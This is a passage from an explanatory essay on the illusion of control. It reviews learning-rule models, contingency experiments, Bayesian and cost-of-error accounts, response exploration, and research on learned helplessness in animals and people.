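The second coincidence adds less than the first because the outcome is no longer a complete surprise. The failure on the third trial brings the person's belief in the action back down to 0.27, which is still a fair amount. On the fourth trial, the outcome occurs without the action, so only the background gains strength. The more the person expects the outcome from the background alone, the less their belief in the action will grow the next time the action and outcome coincide.

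With enough trials with and without the action, this competition corrects the error. When the person does not act, surprises adjust the background's strength until it equals, on average, the probability of the outcome without the action. When she acts, they adjust the combined strength of the background and the action until it equals, on average, the probability of the outcome with the action. The action's own strength therefore settles at the difference between those probabilities, ΔP, which is zero in a null contingency.

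The rule takes time to reach the right answer, however. Suppose that a person acts on three quarters of trials and the outcome occurs on three quarters of them whatever she does. With the same learning rates, the action's strength peaks at an average of 0.47 after 11 trials, then falls to 0.29 after 48 and 0.01 after 288. If the outcome occurs on only a quarter of trials, each of these figures is a third as large. If the outcome still occurs on three quarters of trials but she acts on only a quarter, the peak is 0.26. The rule therefore produces the effects of both the action rate and the outcome rate without any wish to feel in control, even in someone who will eventually get the right answer.

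The exception is a person who acts on every trial. She never sees the background without the action, so the action keeps its larger share of the credit. In this example, the action's strength settles at 0.56, and further trials don't change it.

### Whether long experience corrects the error

Most experiments on the illusion have between 40 and 100 trials, so the errors they find could be the temporary kind that the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. To test this, Barberia and colleagues showed 150 psychology students the records of patients who did or did not take a useless drug. Three quarters of the patients took it, and the recovery rate was three quarters with or without it. Half of the students first rated the drug after 48 patients, and the other half after 288.

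Both groups gave about the same ratings, and those who had seen 288 patients rated the drug 55 out of 100 on average. According to the rule, nearly all of the illusion should have gone after that many patients. The data were about five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which the researchers describe as moderate evidence.

The students' predictions show that they kept learning after the first few dozen patients, so the rule cannot be defended on the grounds that they had stopped. Students had to predict whether each patient would recover before seeing the outcome. In the first 48 trials, they predicted recovery for 50% of the untreated patients. In the last 48 trials of the longer version, they predicted it for 73%, which is close to the true rate. Their predictions for treated patients hardly changed, at 82% and 86%. The gap therefore narrowed, much as the rule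 requires, but the ratings of the drug did not fall.

Ng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a second experiment, in which the light and the shock each occurred on half of the trials. Participants accurately estimated how often the shock came with the light and how often without it, but still rated the light as a cause. The rule has difficulty explaining this. Under the rule, the strength of a cause is the difference between what a person expects with it and without it, so someone who expects the same in both cases should give a rating of zero. The rule may describe how people learn to expect outcomes, but their causal ratings seem to involve a further step.

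Rules that weight the evidence unequally can more easily explain why illusions of control persist after long experience. Suppose that people subtract the recovery rate of untreated patients from that of treated ones, but give the untreated rate only 60% of its proper weight. If both rates are 75%, they will arrive at 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 instead of 0, whether they have seen 48 patients or 288.

How often people give an opinion does seem to matter. The students who rated the drug after 48 patients went on to see the other 240, answering the same questions after every 48. Their final ratings averaged 44, compared with 55 among those who had answered only once. Each time, the researchers had also asked how many of 100 new patients would recover with the drug and how many without it, which may have drawn attention to untreated patients. This may also be why some earlier studies found that the illusion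 faded.

Even the decline under repeated questioning varied between students. García-Arch and colleagues reanalysed the students' ratings and sorted them by how they had changed. For 59% of the students, ratings stayed high throughout, while the rest started lower and fell further. The group whose ratings stayed high made up 71% of the sample in a replication and 77% in a study of 300 people chosen to represent the British population. The sorting method always produces more than one group, so these figures do not prove that there are two kinds of people, but they do show that a falling average can hide a majority who have not changed their minds.

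### Studies in which ratings follow contingency

Experiments from the 1980s and early 1990s show that people can judge contingency, although Jenkins and Ward's results might suggest otherwise. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, describe a 1987 study by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome with a probability of 0.85 in every condition. The conditions differed only in how often the outcome occurred without a press, and ratings of control varied accordingly. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* sums up later work similarly, reporting that people are generally sensitive to the strength and direction of real contingencies but consistently make the error of giving positive ratings when the contingency is zero.

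A later experiment can be used to compare the effects of contingency and success. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity* (Shanks and Dickinson, 1991), 12 people could press a space bar whenever they liked during two-minute problems, and a triangle on the screen sometimes flashed. The computer divided each problem into one-second intervals. In three of the problems, the probability of a flash was 87.5% in an interval with a press and 12.5%, 50% or 87.5% in an interval without one, so ΔP was 0.75, 0.375 or zero.

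As ΔP fell, the triangle flashed more often. Given how often people pressed, it would have flashed in about 45% of the seconds in the first problem, 60% in the second and 88% in the third. People's ratings of their control went down, although only the drop between the first two problems was statistically reliable. If they had judged control by the number of flashes, their ratings would have gone up.

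The number of coincidences does not explain the ratings well either. In a fourth problem, the chance of a flash was 12.5% whether or not people pressed, and they saw about 6 coincidences, compared with about 27 when the chance was 87.5% either way. The ratings for these two problems did not differ reliably, but they did differ in the usual direction, and with 12 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the outcome rate.

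Edward Wasserman's laboratory found much the same pattern with a key and a flashing light. Ratings fell as the light came on more often by itself, but when pressing the key made no difference, people still gave higher ratings if the light was frequent. Wasserman, Elek and colleagues later suggested in *Rating Causal Relations* (1993) that a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model might account for their results. The model can explain both findings because the action's strength moves towards ΔP but starts out too high when outcomes are common.

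In Jenkins and Ward's 1965 experiments, participants had to press one of two buttons on every trial, so they never saw what happened when they did nothing. In 1980, Lorraine Allan and Jenkins compared this arrangement with a single button that people could press or leave alone. With one button, the outcome rate still affected people's judgments of control, but less than it did with two.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can explain this. With two equally good buttons, the background never appears without one of them, so the rule attributes some of the successes to the buttons. With the learning rates used above, and if nothing between trials changes the strengths, each button's strength settles at 60% of the success rate, which is 0.48 when people succeed 80% of the time and 0.08 when they succeed 13% of the time. The buttons make no difference in either case, but a person who reports the buttons'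 strengths will claim far more control in the first. On this reading, the two-button task made it nearly impossible to distinguish control from success.

Instructions also differed. Shanks and Dickinson told the people judging the space bar that it would help to press it some of the time and leave it alone the rest, and Matute and colleagues note that other studies with accurate judgments gave similar advice. But asking people to judge carefully is not enough to make them accurate. Half of Jenkins and Ward's participants were trying to learn how to control the lights, and their ratings still rose with their successes. Practice with several contingencies can't explain the difference either. Ng and colleagues point out that people judge better when they can compare problems, but Jenkins and Ward's participants also had five to compare.

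The later studies also have limits. Penton and colleagues object that each person made very few judgments, and that people who choose when to press see different evidence from one another. Ratings that fall when ΔP falls also show only that people can tell more control from less, and they may still overestimate their control at every level.

Timing also matters, which fits the idea that people learn by association. In a second experiment, Shanks and Dickinson delayed the flash by up to four seconds after the press. People rated a working key lower as the delay grew, but still above a key that did nothing. Animals also respond less when a reward comes late. Jenkins and Ward had thought that leaving timing out of their own task might have made it unusually hard, since in everyday life effects tend to quickly follow their causes.

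People may still learn equally well from frequent and infrequent outcomes but report what they have learned differently. *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment* describes experiments that separated learning from reporting by having each participant classify many short streams of events. A higher outcome rate had little effect on how well people told contingencies apart, but it changed how readily they reported one. If this holds for ordinary ratings, part of the outcome-rate effect arises after learning, when people decide how much evidence they need before saying that one thing influences another.

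## The view that imprecise evidence explains the errors

If frequent outcomes make people more willing to report influence without making them worse at detecting it, their ratings are a poor guide to what they have learned. Some researchers go further and question whether people are biased at all towards believing they have control. In their view, people are unsure how much influence they have, and when they have none, any error they make must be an overestimate.

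### Errors at the end of the scale

Suppose everyone's rating of their control is off by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, half too high and half too low. If true control is 50, the errors cancel and the average rating is 50. If true control is 0, the people who would have rated it too low can't go below 0, so they answer 0 while the others answer 20, and the average is 10. At a true control of 100, the average is 90 for the same reason. Nobody in this example is biased towards claiming control, but an experimenter who tests only cases where people have no control may conclude from the average of 10 that people overestimate it.

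Ng and colleagues point out that a scale starting at zero can also mislead people who would otherwise answer correctly. The right answer is at the bottom of the scale, and participants may be reluctant to choose an extreme.

Purely random errors would average about zero on a scale from −100 to 100. Most of the illusion remained when Ng and colleagues used such a scale, so something must also pull judgments upward.

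### Mixing the evidence with a guess

People's judgments may be pulled towards what they expected before they saw any evidence. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy begin with the fact that people often have imperfect information, and argue that research on overconfidence has trouble explaining how often people are underconfident. Gino and colleagues, including Moore, applied this thinking to control and suggested that a judgment combines the frequency a person observed, some error, and the person's prior beliefs.

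Relying partly on prior beliefs is not a mistake in itself. Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz (2018), in *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?*, give the example of someone who at first considers every probability of success equally likely, then sees four successes in five trials. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the average of her revised beliefs is 5/7, or about 0.71, which is lower than the 0.8 success rate she saw. This average gives a weight of 5/7 to the rate she saw and 2/7 to an initial guess of 0.5.

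The same arithmetic can produce errors about control in both directions. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 0.6 to the evidence and 0.4 to a prior guess that she has half of the possible control:

judged control = 0.6 × actual control + 0.4 × 0.5

| Actual control | Judged control | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 | +0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

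The errors at the two ends are equal and opposite.

But this depends on her prior guess. If she had guessed zero, the formula would make her underrate her control at every level above zero and never overrate it. Someone with no relevant knowledge should guess zero, because if she considers every success rate equally likely both when she acts and when she does not, her best guess is that acting makes no difference. Uncertainty alone would therefore lower her ratings, and she will overrate her control only if she expected to have some.

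The disagreement is then about whether that expectation is reasonable. Harris and Osman (2012) argue in *The illusion of control: A Bayesian perspective* that it is. They treat the illusion as a by-product of a rational but uncertain judgment about whether one controls an outcome. They say that people, given their past experience, should be prone to see skill in chance outcomes. Most of the buttons a person has pressed did something, so she has good reason to expect that a new one will too.

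### Experiments with high control

If people mix evidence with a moderate guess, they should underrate their control when they have a lot of it. Gino and colleagues tested this in three studies. Jason Collins describes one set of conditions in his 2016 blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control*. Participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those at 0% or 15% tended to overrate their control, those at 85% underrated it, and those at 100% judged it accurately. Gino and colleagues concluded that people estimate their control imperfectly, and that overestimation had looked general because earlier researchers concentrated on situations where people have little control.

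The accurate judgments at 100% do not fit the weighted guess, which predicts one of its largest errors there. They also do not fit random error on a limited scale, since people with complete control can err only downward. Both explanations can account for these judgments if the uncertainty disappears at 100%. When an outcome follows every action and never occurs without one, a person sees no exceptions that might make her doubt her control. She could sensibly give such evidence nearly all the weight, but then the weights must change with the evidence instead of staying at 0.6 and 0.4.

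The data also need independent support, because Harvard found that Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who collected and held the data for their joint papers, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this one. He never had access to the raw data and is not sure he has what he would need to reproduce the published results. The third author, Zachariah Sharek, gave no information. Moore also reports that a preregistered replication of the second study, with its plan fixed in advance, largely matched the original results. One of the original authors ran this replication, but it does not rely on data that Gino handled.

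Other laboratories have found similar errors, though the evidence is limited. In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button on each of 40 trials, and varied how much this affected a green light, up to a contingency of 0.75. According to Czupryna and colleagues, the students overrated their control when it was low and underrated it when it was high. Jenkins and Ward's scorers gave the same rating to two different positive contingencies, which also looks like a moderate guess that hardly responds to the evidence. But when the contingency was zero, their ratings rose with their successes, which a fixed guess cannot explain.

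Czupryna and colleagues ran their own test with 51 finance students in Kraków. The students watched a simulated share price for nine rounds of 50 steps each and could try to steer it with the cursor. Steering made a rise more likely in three rounds, less likely in three others, and had no effect in the remaining three. After each round, the students estimated how probable a rise had been with and without steering. The researchers expected them to start by assuming they had moderate influence and to stay too close to that assumption, exaggerating weak influence and underrating strong influence. The results supported this only partially, and did not support a rival hypothesis that involvement in steering makes people overrate their control.

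A larger experiment shows how much the definition of control matters. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, told students that they might have to fill in boxes for 2 or 20 minutes, depending on which letter they picked. The students did not know which letter stood for which period. Some chose among identical letters and others from a mixed set, and 496 students gave usable answers. Students choosing between an A and a B rated their control at about 26% on average. Those choosing between two As rated it at about 3% if they answered before picking and 13% if they answered afterwards. With three or more options, mixed sets did not reliably raise the ratings.

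Cramer and colleagues measure control by the share of possible pairs of options that lead to different outcomes. By that standard, students choosing between an A and a B had complete control and greatly underrated it. But they could not use their choice to get the short period, and ΔP was zero for everyone. If control means the ability to bring about what one wants, their estimate of 26% was too high.

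Underrating high control may have worse consequences than overrating low control. Collins notes that people influence many outcomes in daily life, and someone who believes nothing she does matters may stop trying. If the bias reverses at high levels of control, advising people to assume they have less control than they think could do harm.

### What people expect before they see any evidence

The explanation assumes that people expect some influence before an experiment begins. Lee, Chow and colleagues (2023) measured this expectation in *Assessing Distributions of Causal Beliefs in the Illusory Causation Task*. In their first experiment, 101 adults imagined that they were scientists studying the effect of a made-up chemical on cell growth. Before seeing any results, 58 of them divided 20 balls among five possibilities according to how strongly they believed each one: that the chemical strongly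 prevented growth, weakly prevented it, had no effect, weakly caused it, or strongly caused it. These 58 also gave a single rating on a two-sided scale. All 101 then saw 48 tissue samples. Half of the samples had been treated with the chemical, and cells grew in half of the treated samples and half of the untreated ones.

At the start, participants put most of their balls on the two options in which the chemical caused growth, and few on "no effect" or prevention. After the 48 samples, "no effect" had the most balls. Among those who had stated their beliefs at the start, the average rating was no longer reliably above zero, while the other 43 still rated the chemical as a cause. Lee and colleagues suspected that having to consider every possibility had protected the first group from the illusion, but in a second experiment, about a drug and a disease, both groups still showed some of it.

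Most participants spread their balls over several options even after seeing all the evidence. A rating of 20 may therefore come from someone who thinks that the chemical probably does nothing but might do something. The results are good evidence that people expect an effect beforehand and remain uncertain afterwards. It is less clear that the expectation causes the error, because participants who leaned more strongly towards an effect at the start did not reliably lean more strongly towards one at the end. Lee and colleagues point out that many people ended with no lean, which makes such a link hard to detect. They also suggest that the setting may have created the expectation, since participants could assume that scientists test only promising chemicals.

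A more serious difficulty is that a prior guess should matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the judge's guess counts for as much as 32 trials. After 48 trials, the evidence has a weight of 48/80, or 0.6, and she rates a useless drug at 0.20. After 288 trials, its weight is 288/320, or 0.9, and her rating should fall to 0.05. Barberia and colleagues compared 48 trials with 288 and found about the same ratings after both.

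A defender can reply that the imprecision arises later, when people turn what they remember into a rating, so more trials do not reduce it. This fits Ng and colleagues' finding that participants estimated both shock rates accurately but still called the light a cause. But if people have accurate evidence and misuse it, imprecise evidence no longer explains their errors.

Noise alone also doesn't predict that the outcome rate will affect people's judgments. The ΔP they experience varies by chance around zero, and by the same amount whether the outcome occurs on 25% or 75% of trials, yet people claim more control when it occurs on 75%.

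### Chance correlations between hand and screen

Even precise observation can produce false claims of control if the evidence is misleading. In studies of perception, people looking for a faint signal in random noise are most likely to report one when the noise happens to resemble it. Yon and colleagues proposed that people likewise claim control when an event happens to match their actions.

To test the idea, researchers had 48 adults move one hand in an anticlockwise circle while wearing glasses that hid the hand. A motion tracker recorded the movement. On each of 300 trials, a white dot circled on a screen for two seconds. The dot followed the hand on half of the trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the rest. Participants knew that both kinds of trial were equally likely, and after each one they said whether they had controlled the dot.

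They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of the trials where they did not. They missed complete control about one time in eight, which is further evidence that people can underrate high control, but mistakenly claiming control was much more common.

The researchers then calculated how closely the dot's path matched the hand's on each trial. The closer the match, the more likely participants were to claim control, even when they had none. The curves fitted to their answers showed no general tendency to claim control regardless of the evidence. Yon and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the curves estimate what people would say if hand and dot were unrelated, but on most trials the two were positively correlated. Everyone made the same circular movement, so a replayed circle often looked much like the current one.

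They also ran simulations in which they paired hand movements and dot movements at random, calculated how well each pair matched, and used each participant's curve to predict how often that person would claim control. The simulated participants leaned towards claiming control, as the real ones had, but much less strongly (0.22 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.71). Sensitivity to chance matches was enough to produce an illusion in the simulation, but one less than a third as large as they had observed.

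A further analysis compared two models of how people decide. In both, a person gathers evidence until she has enough to answer "I controlled it" or "I didn't". The "sensitive agent" gathers evidence for control faster when hand and dot match well. The "grandiose agent" does the same, but can also start closer to one of the answers, as someone with an inflated view of her influence would. The false claims of control simulated with the sensitive agent accounted for 66.5% of the differences between participants in the strength of the illusion. Adding the grandiose agent raised this to 66.9%, not a reliable improvement.

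The comparison counts against one form of inflated belief, a bias toward believing one has control that stays the same whatever the evidence. It does not show that people require the right amount of evidence before concluding that they have control. Someone's judgments may closely follow how well the dot matches her hand, and she may still accept too weak a match as proof.

Yon and colleagues reply that accepting a weak match can be sensible, because people often have real but unreliable influence, for example over a temperamental friend or an uncooperative coffee machine. They call their study a proof of concept, which shows that the illusion can arise this way but not that it always does. They also acknowledge that people show the illusion in card games before any outcome has appeared. At that point players have no chance match to respond to, although earlier experience may have shaped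 their expectations.

### When overrating control is the cheaper mistake

If people cannot avoid mistakes, it may be best for them to lean towards the less harmful ones. Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the cost of misperception*, use a mathematical model to identify these mistakes. In the model, a person has either a lot of control over her own well-being or little, and she does not know which. The evidence gives her a probability *p* of being the high-control type. She memorises a number and later recalls it with a random error, which is equally likely to be upward or downward. She then makes whatever choice looks best given the number she recalls.

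Memorising *p* itself would make her right on average, but this is not generally the best strategy, because some errors do no harm. Suppose she can take a salaried job worth 2 to her whether her control is high or low, or start a business worth 3 if her control is high and 1 if it is low. The business is the better choice if the probability of high control is above 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, the business is worth 2.2 on average. If she recalls 0.8, she still starts the business and loses nothing by the error, but if she recalls 0.4, she takes the job and is 0.2 worse off on average.

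An error therefore matters only when it carries her past a *tie*, a probability at which two options look equally good. Gossner and Steiner average over all the decisions she might face and show that the expected loss from recalling *q* when the truth is *p* is

L(p, q) = ∫ v″(s)(s − p) ds, taken from p to q

v(s) is the average payoff of someone who correctly believes that her probability of high control is *s*. Its second derivative, v″(s), reflects how often ties occur at *s* and how quickly the options' values diverge on either side. The term (s − p) makes the payoff lost at a tie larger the further *s* is from the true probability, *p*.

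The argument for overrating control depends on the assumption that choices usually matter more to people with high control. This could be because talented people's actions have larger consequences, or because luck affects their results less. If the assumption holds, then the more probable it is that a person has high control, the more her options tend to differ in value and the less often they are tied. Overestimating that probability therefore leads to fewer bad choices than underestimating it by the same amount.

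The difference can be large. Suppose that each option's payoff has one part that control does not affect and another that counts three times as much for the high-control type, and that both parts vary equally across options. Mistaking a probability of 0.5 for 0.3 then reduces the person's payoff by about 1.9 times as much as mistaking it for 0.7, so she does best to memorise a number somewhat above the truth. This is so even though she gains nothing from feeling in control, whereas the explanation based on self-esteem requires flattering beliefs to be pleasant.

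Someone who knew that her memory overstated her probability could correct for it. Gossner and Steiner therefore consider a person who remembers only whether her probability was "high" or "low", but interprets this correctly. Under the same assumption about control, the best dividing line between "high" and "low" is below 0.5. Suppose that people's true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the line is at 0.4. Then 60% of people will believe that they have a 0.7 chance of high control, and 40% that they have a 0.2 chance. Most people consider themselves likely to have high control, yet the average belief is 0.5, which is correct. A survey in which most people rated their own control as high would therefore not be enough to show that they were wrong.

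The conclusion depends on the assumption that choices matter more to people with high control. If they mattered more to people with low control, the same mathematics would favour underrating control. The model also concerns a person's general belief about herself, and Gossner and Steiner do not test it in an experiment. It offers a reason why people might expect influence over an unfamiliar button, but it does not predict how much influence they will report after pressing it 40 times.

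If the model is right, showing that people overrate their control is not enough to justify correcting them, because more accurate beliefs could lead to worse choices. Gossner and Steiner allow that a correction can help when the person offering it knows something about the decision that evolution could not have taken into account. For instance, someone who understands roulette can tell a player that how she places her chips does not affect where the ball lands.

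## How the choice of when to act shapes what people learn

Without advice, a roulette player can learn that her way of placing chips makes no difference only by varying it and comparing the results. Psychologists use the term *response exploration* for varying one's actions, including by sometimes not acting, to find out what difference they make. Someone who wants the outcome has a reason not to explore. If a cheap tablet might relieve a headache, skipping it risks a longer headache. A person in pain therefore takes it every time and never sees how her headaches would have gone without it.

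Suppose she has 50 trials and succeeds on 76% of them whatever she does. If she acts on 48, she will see about 36 coincidences, and only two trials will show her what happens otherwise. Even if she calculates ΔP perfectly, the answer will be mostly noise. The standard error gives the typical distance between the ΔP she experiences and the true one:

standard error of ΔP = √[0.76 × 0.24 × (1/trials with the action + 1/trials without it)]

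If she acts on 48 trials and rests on 2, the standard error is 0.31. If she acts on 25 and rests on 25, she sees about 19 coincidences and the standard error falls to 0.12.

### Trying to succeed and trying to find out

In *Illusion of Control*, Matute (1996) gave people outcomes that did not depend on what they did. Participants who had to obtain the outcome acted at almost every opportunity and developed a strong illusion of control. Those who had to behave like scientists and find out how much control was possible acted about half the time and judged accurately. Matute concluded that the illusion is a side effect of acting so often, which prevents people from learning that the outcome would have been just as frequent if they had done nothing.

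But the two instructions may differ in more than how often they lead people to act. Asking someone to find out how much control is possible also suggests that there may be none.

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, tried to isolate the action rate. In their task, a screen flashes for one second, then goes black, and the participant has to bring the flash back by pressing the space bar. The instructions say that the flash returns after one second if she succeeds and after five if she fails. In fact, the computer follows a fixed list of 50 intervals, 38 short and 12 long, so the flash returns after one second 76% of the time whether or not she presses. She then rates from 0 to 100 how far the flashes depended on what she did.

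In the first study, 49 psychology students pressed on 75% of trials on average. Half pressed on 88% or more, which left them at most six trials to see what happened when they didn't press. They rated their control at 37 on average, although they had none.

The researchers also measured symptoms of depression, because some earlier experiments had suggested that people in low mood are better at noticing when they lack control. Students with more symptoms pressed less and gave somewhat lower ratings. The researchers then analysed symptoms and action rate together to see whether mood affected the ratings by changing how often students pressed. Action rate still predicted the ratings, with a standardised coefficient of 0.40, meaning that students one standard deviation higher in action rate gave ratings 0.40 standard deviations higher. The coefficient for symptoms shrank from −0.27 to −0.06. This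 suggests that students with more symptoms gave lower ratings mainly because they pressed less.

But the link between pressing and ratings could also run the other way, since a student who comes to believe that pressing works has a reason to press more. In the second study, the researchers tried to set the action rate themselves. They encouraged 103 internet volunteers to press often, and told another 95 to press on only half of the trials to find out whether they could control the flashes. The first group pressed on 65% of trials and the second on 48%. Across both groups, people who pressed more gave higher ratings (a coefficient of 0.33), and symptoms of depression no longer predicted either pressing or ratings. After the researchers adjusted for the action rate, the instructions made no further difference. This partly answers the worry about the hint.

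The comparison between the groups is less convincing. Ratings averaged 26 among those told to press half the time and 31 among the others. Chance could easily have produced this difference of 4.5 points, which has a standard error of about 4.4. Based on the correlation, a difference of 0.17 in action rate should correspond to a difference of about six points in ratings. The result is therefore compatible with the theory, but the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. The coefficient of 0.33 largely reflects differences in how often people pressed when given the same instructions, and their beliefs may still have influenced those differences.

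This objection is weaker for experiments that limited how often people could act. Matute and colleagues describe one in which half of the participants had only enough of a useless drug for a few patients, while the rest had plenty. Those with plenty gave the drug more often and rated it as more effective. People also give higher ratings when they only watch a drug go to many patients, as in the earlier comparison of 75% with 25%. There the experimenter decides who gets the drug, so the viewer's belief cannot affect how often it is given.

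Belief also influences action. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* describes a task in which people decided when to use a medicine that did nothing. Believers used it more often than sceptics, which statistically accounted for their stronger illusion that it worked. A person who expects an action to work may therefore act more, see more coincidences and end up more convinced.

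### Better evidence or fewer coincidences

A person who acts half the time instead of nearly always can better compare what happens when she acts with what happens when she doesn't, and she also sees fewer coincidences between her action and the outcome. Either difference could lower her rating of her own control. We can tell these explanations apart by looking at people who seldom act, because they see few coincidences but also have a poor comparison. The table shows what to expect over 50 trials with a 76% success rate. Its last column gives the average strength that the Rescorla–Wagner rule assigns to the action after those trials, with the learning rates used earlier.

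| Trials with the action | Expected coincidences | Standard error of ΔP | Strength of the action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 19 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 38 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 48 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Someone who acts twice has evidence just as poor as someone who acts 48 times, but poor evidence alone does not seem to be enough to cause the illusion. People who see a useless drug go to three quarters of patients rate it higher than people who see it go to a quarter, although both samples are equally uneven. Ratings rise with the number of coincidences, as the rule predicts.

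Poor evidence doesn't by itself push ΔP upwards either. Suppose the person who acts 48 times succeeds on 76% of those trials. She has a 58% chance of also succeeding on both trials without the action, which gives an experienced ΔP of −0.24. She has a 36% chance of succeeding on only one of them, for a ΔP of 0.26, and a 6% chance of succeeding on neither, for a ΔP of 0.76. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is zero. If people reported the ΔP they experienced, more than half of those who acted this often would say that acting made things worse.

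In *Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2011) report two experiments in which people could respond freely. How often they acted predicted their ratings better than the contingency they had actually experienced.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Yon and colleagues that people claim control when a dot happens to move like their hand. But people in that experiment moved on every trial and could compare the dot's whole path with their hand's, so they could judge the match without seeing what the dot did when their hand was still. In a task with one press and one flash, people have no paths to compare. Chance matches between paths may mislead people in the first kind of task, while a large number of coincidences may mislead them in the second.

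A good defence of the view that people lack evidence is that the missing trials matter more than the unevenness. Jenkins and Ward suspected that many people expect no success unless they act. Suppose, more mildly, that a person begins by expecting success on three trials out of four with the action and one out of four without it, and gives each guess as much weight as four trials. After acting on 48 of the 50 trials, she will estimate the success rate at 76% with the action and 42% without it, so she will judge ΔP to be 0.34. After acting on only 2, she will estimate 75% and 72%, for a ΔP of 0.03. She has given every case its proper weight, yet she claims more control when she acts more, because only trials without the action can correct her guess about what happens without it. Matute's explanation of her 1996 results is close to this.

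If missing evidence causes the error, the error should shrink as a person sees more trials without the action. In the 2011 experiments, it persisted as training went on. It also persisted among Barberia and colleagues' students, who saw 72 untreated patients in the longer version of the task. Missing evidence may explain much of the error in someone who has held back from acting on only two trials out of 50, but it cannot easily explain the error in these students. The extra weight that people give to coincidences can explain it.

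### Learned helplessness

People and animals can also make the opposite mistake, when they stop acting and so never discover control they have. The best-known example is *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), in which Seligman and Maier strapped dogs into a harness and gave them 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For eight others, called the yoked dogs, pressing did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that shock. The yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Eight more dogs received no shocks in the harness.

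A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. The lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock began. The dog could end the shock by jumping over a barrier, or avoid it by jumping before it began. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on nine or more of the ten trials. None of the dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks failed that often, and only one of the dogs that had not been in the harness did. The researchers tested the six yoked dogs that had failed again a week later, and five of them failed on every trial.

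Seligman and Maier explained this *learned helplessness* in terms of contingency. The yoked dogs had learned in the harness that a shock was as likely to end if they did nothing as if they pressed. They expected the same in the box, so they had no incentive to try. On this explanation, their mistake was to apply a correct judgment of their influence to a new situation without testing it.

Some of the helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then endured the next one, so a lack of exploration does not fully explain their behavior. Seligman and Maier suggested that the earlier learning made it harder for the dogs to connect jumping with the end of the shock.

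A second experiment showed that earlier control could protect dogs from becoming helpless. Nine dogs first learned to escape shocks in the box, then received shocks in the harness that they could not stop, and escaped normally when they returned to the box. In the harness, they also pressed the useless panel more than dogs that had not first learned to escape. Another nine dogs also received their first shocks in the box but could not control them, and these dogs were not protected. The experience of control evidently kept the first group trying in the harness, where it did not help, and so they were still trying when they could escape again.

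Helpless dogs could also recover if someone made them act. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, repeatedly forced them to make the response that ended the shock, which reduced their failures to escape. This was in effect forced exploration, because the dogs were not trying the response on their own.

Hiroto (1974) found the same pattern in people, using loud noise instead of shock. One group could stop the noise by pressing a button, a second could not stop it, and a third heard none at this stage. Everyone then faced noise that they could escape with a different device. According to Hiroto and Seligman (1975), people from the second group tended to sit and take the noise, while the others readily escaped it. People were also more helpless when Hiroto had presented the task as a matter of chance rather than skill. Langer's participants seemed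 to treat chance as skill and claimed influence they lacked, but someone who makes the opposite mistake may never look for the response that works.

### The reversal of the theory

Seligman and Maier later changed their minds about what the animals had learned. With Michael Baratta, they explain why in *From helplessness to controllability* (2023). In this account, prolonged shocks make animals passive even if they don't learn that they lack control. Animals can, however, learn that they have control, and this protects them.

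The evidence comes mainly from rats that received shocks to the tail. Some could stop each shock by turning a wheel, while yoked rats received identical shocks that they could not stop. Both kinds of shock excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a group of cells in the brainstem. When these cells release a lot of serotonin, a chemical messenger, they increase fear and interfere with escape. If a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets the brainstem cells.

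Researchers tested this explanation by switching the prefrontal region off and on. When they silenced it, rats with control still learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later they were as bad at escaping as rats without control. When they activated it in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well. Protection therefore depended on activity in the prefrontal cortex, and being able to stop the shocks was neither sufficient nor necessary.

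The revised theory also explains why helplessness usually lasts only two or three days, since the shocks make the brainstem cells oversensitive for about that long. This short duration is hard to understand if the animal has learned a lasting fact about the world. The dogs that still failed after a week are a partial exception, but they had already been through ten trials in the same box, which Seligman and Maier suggested in 1967 might have prolonged the effect.

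Baratta and colleagues found that female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but controlling the shocks protected only the males. The researchers link this difference to two systems for learning an action. The goal-directed system responds to whether the action affects the outcome, while the habit system repeats the action in familiar surroundings regardless. The females mostly used the habit system, and when the researchers shifted them to the goal-directed one, control protected them too. An animal can thus exercise control without learning about it in a way that helps later. It is unknown whether men and women differ in the same way.

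The old and new theories differ on whether a passive animal has wrongly concluded that nothing it does will help. In both, the animal doesn't try jumping, so it gets no new evidence about whether jumping would help.

### Exploring and exploiting

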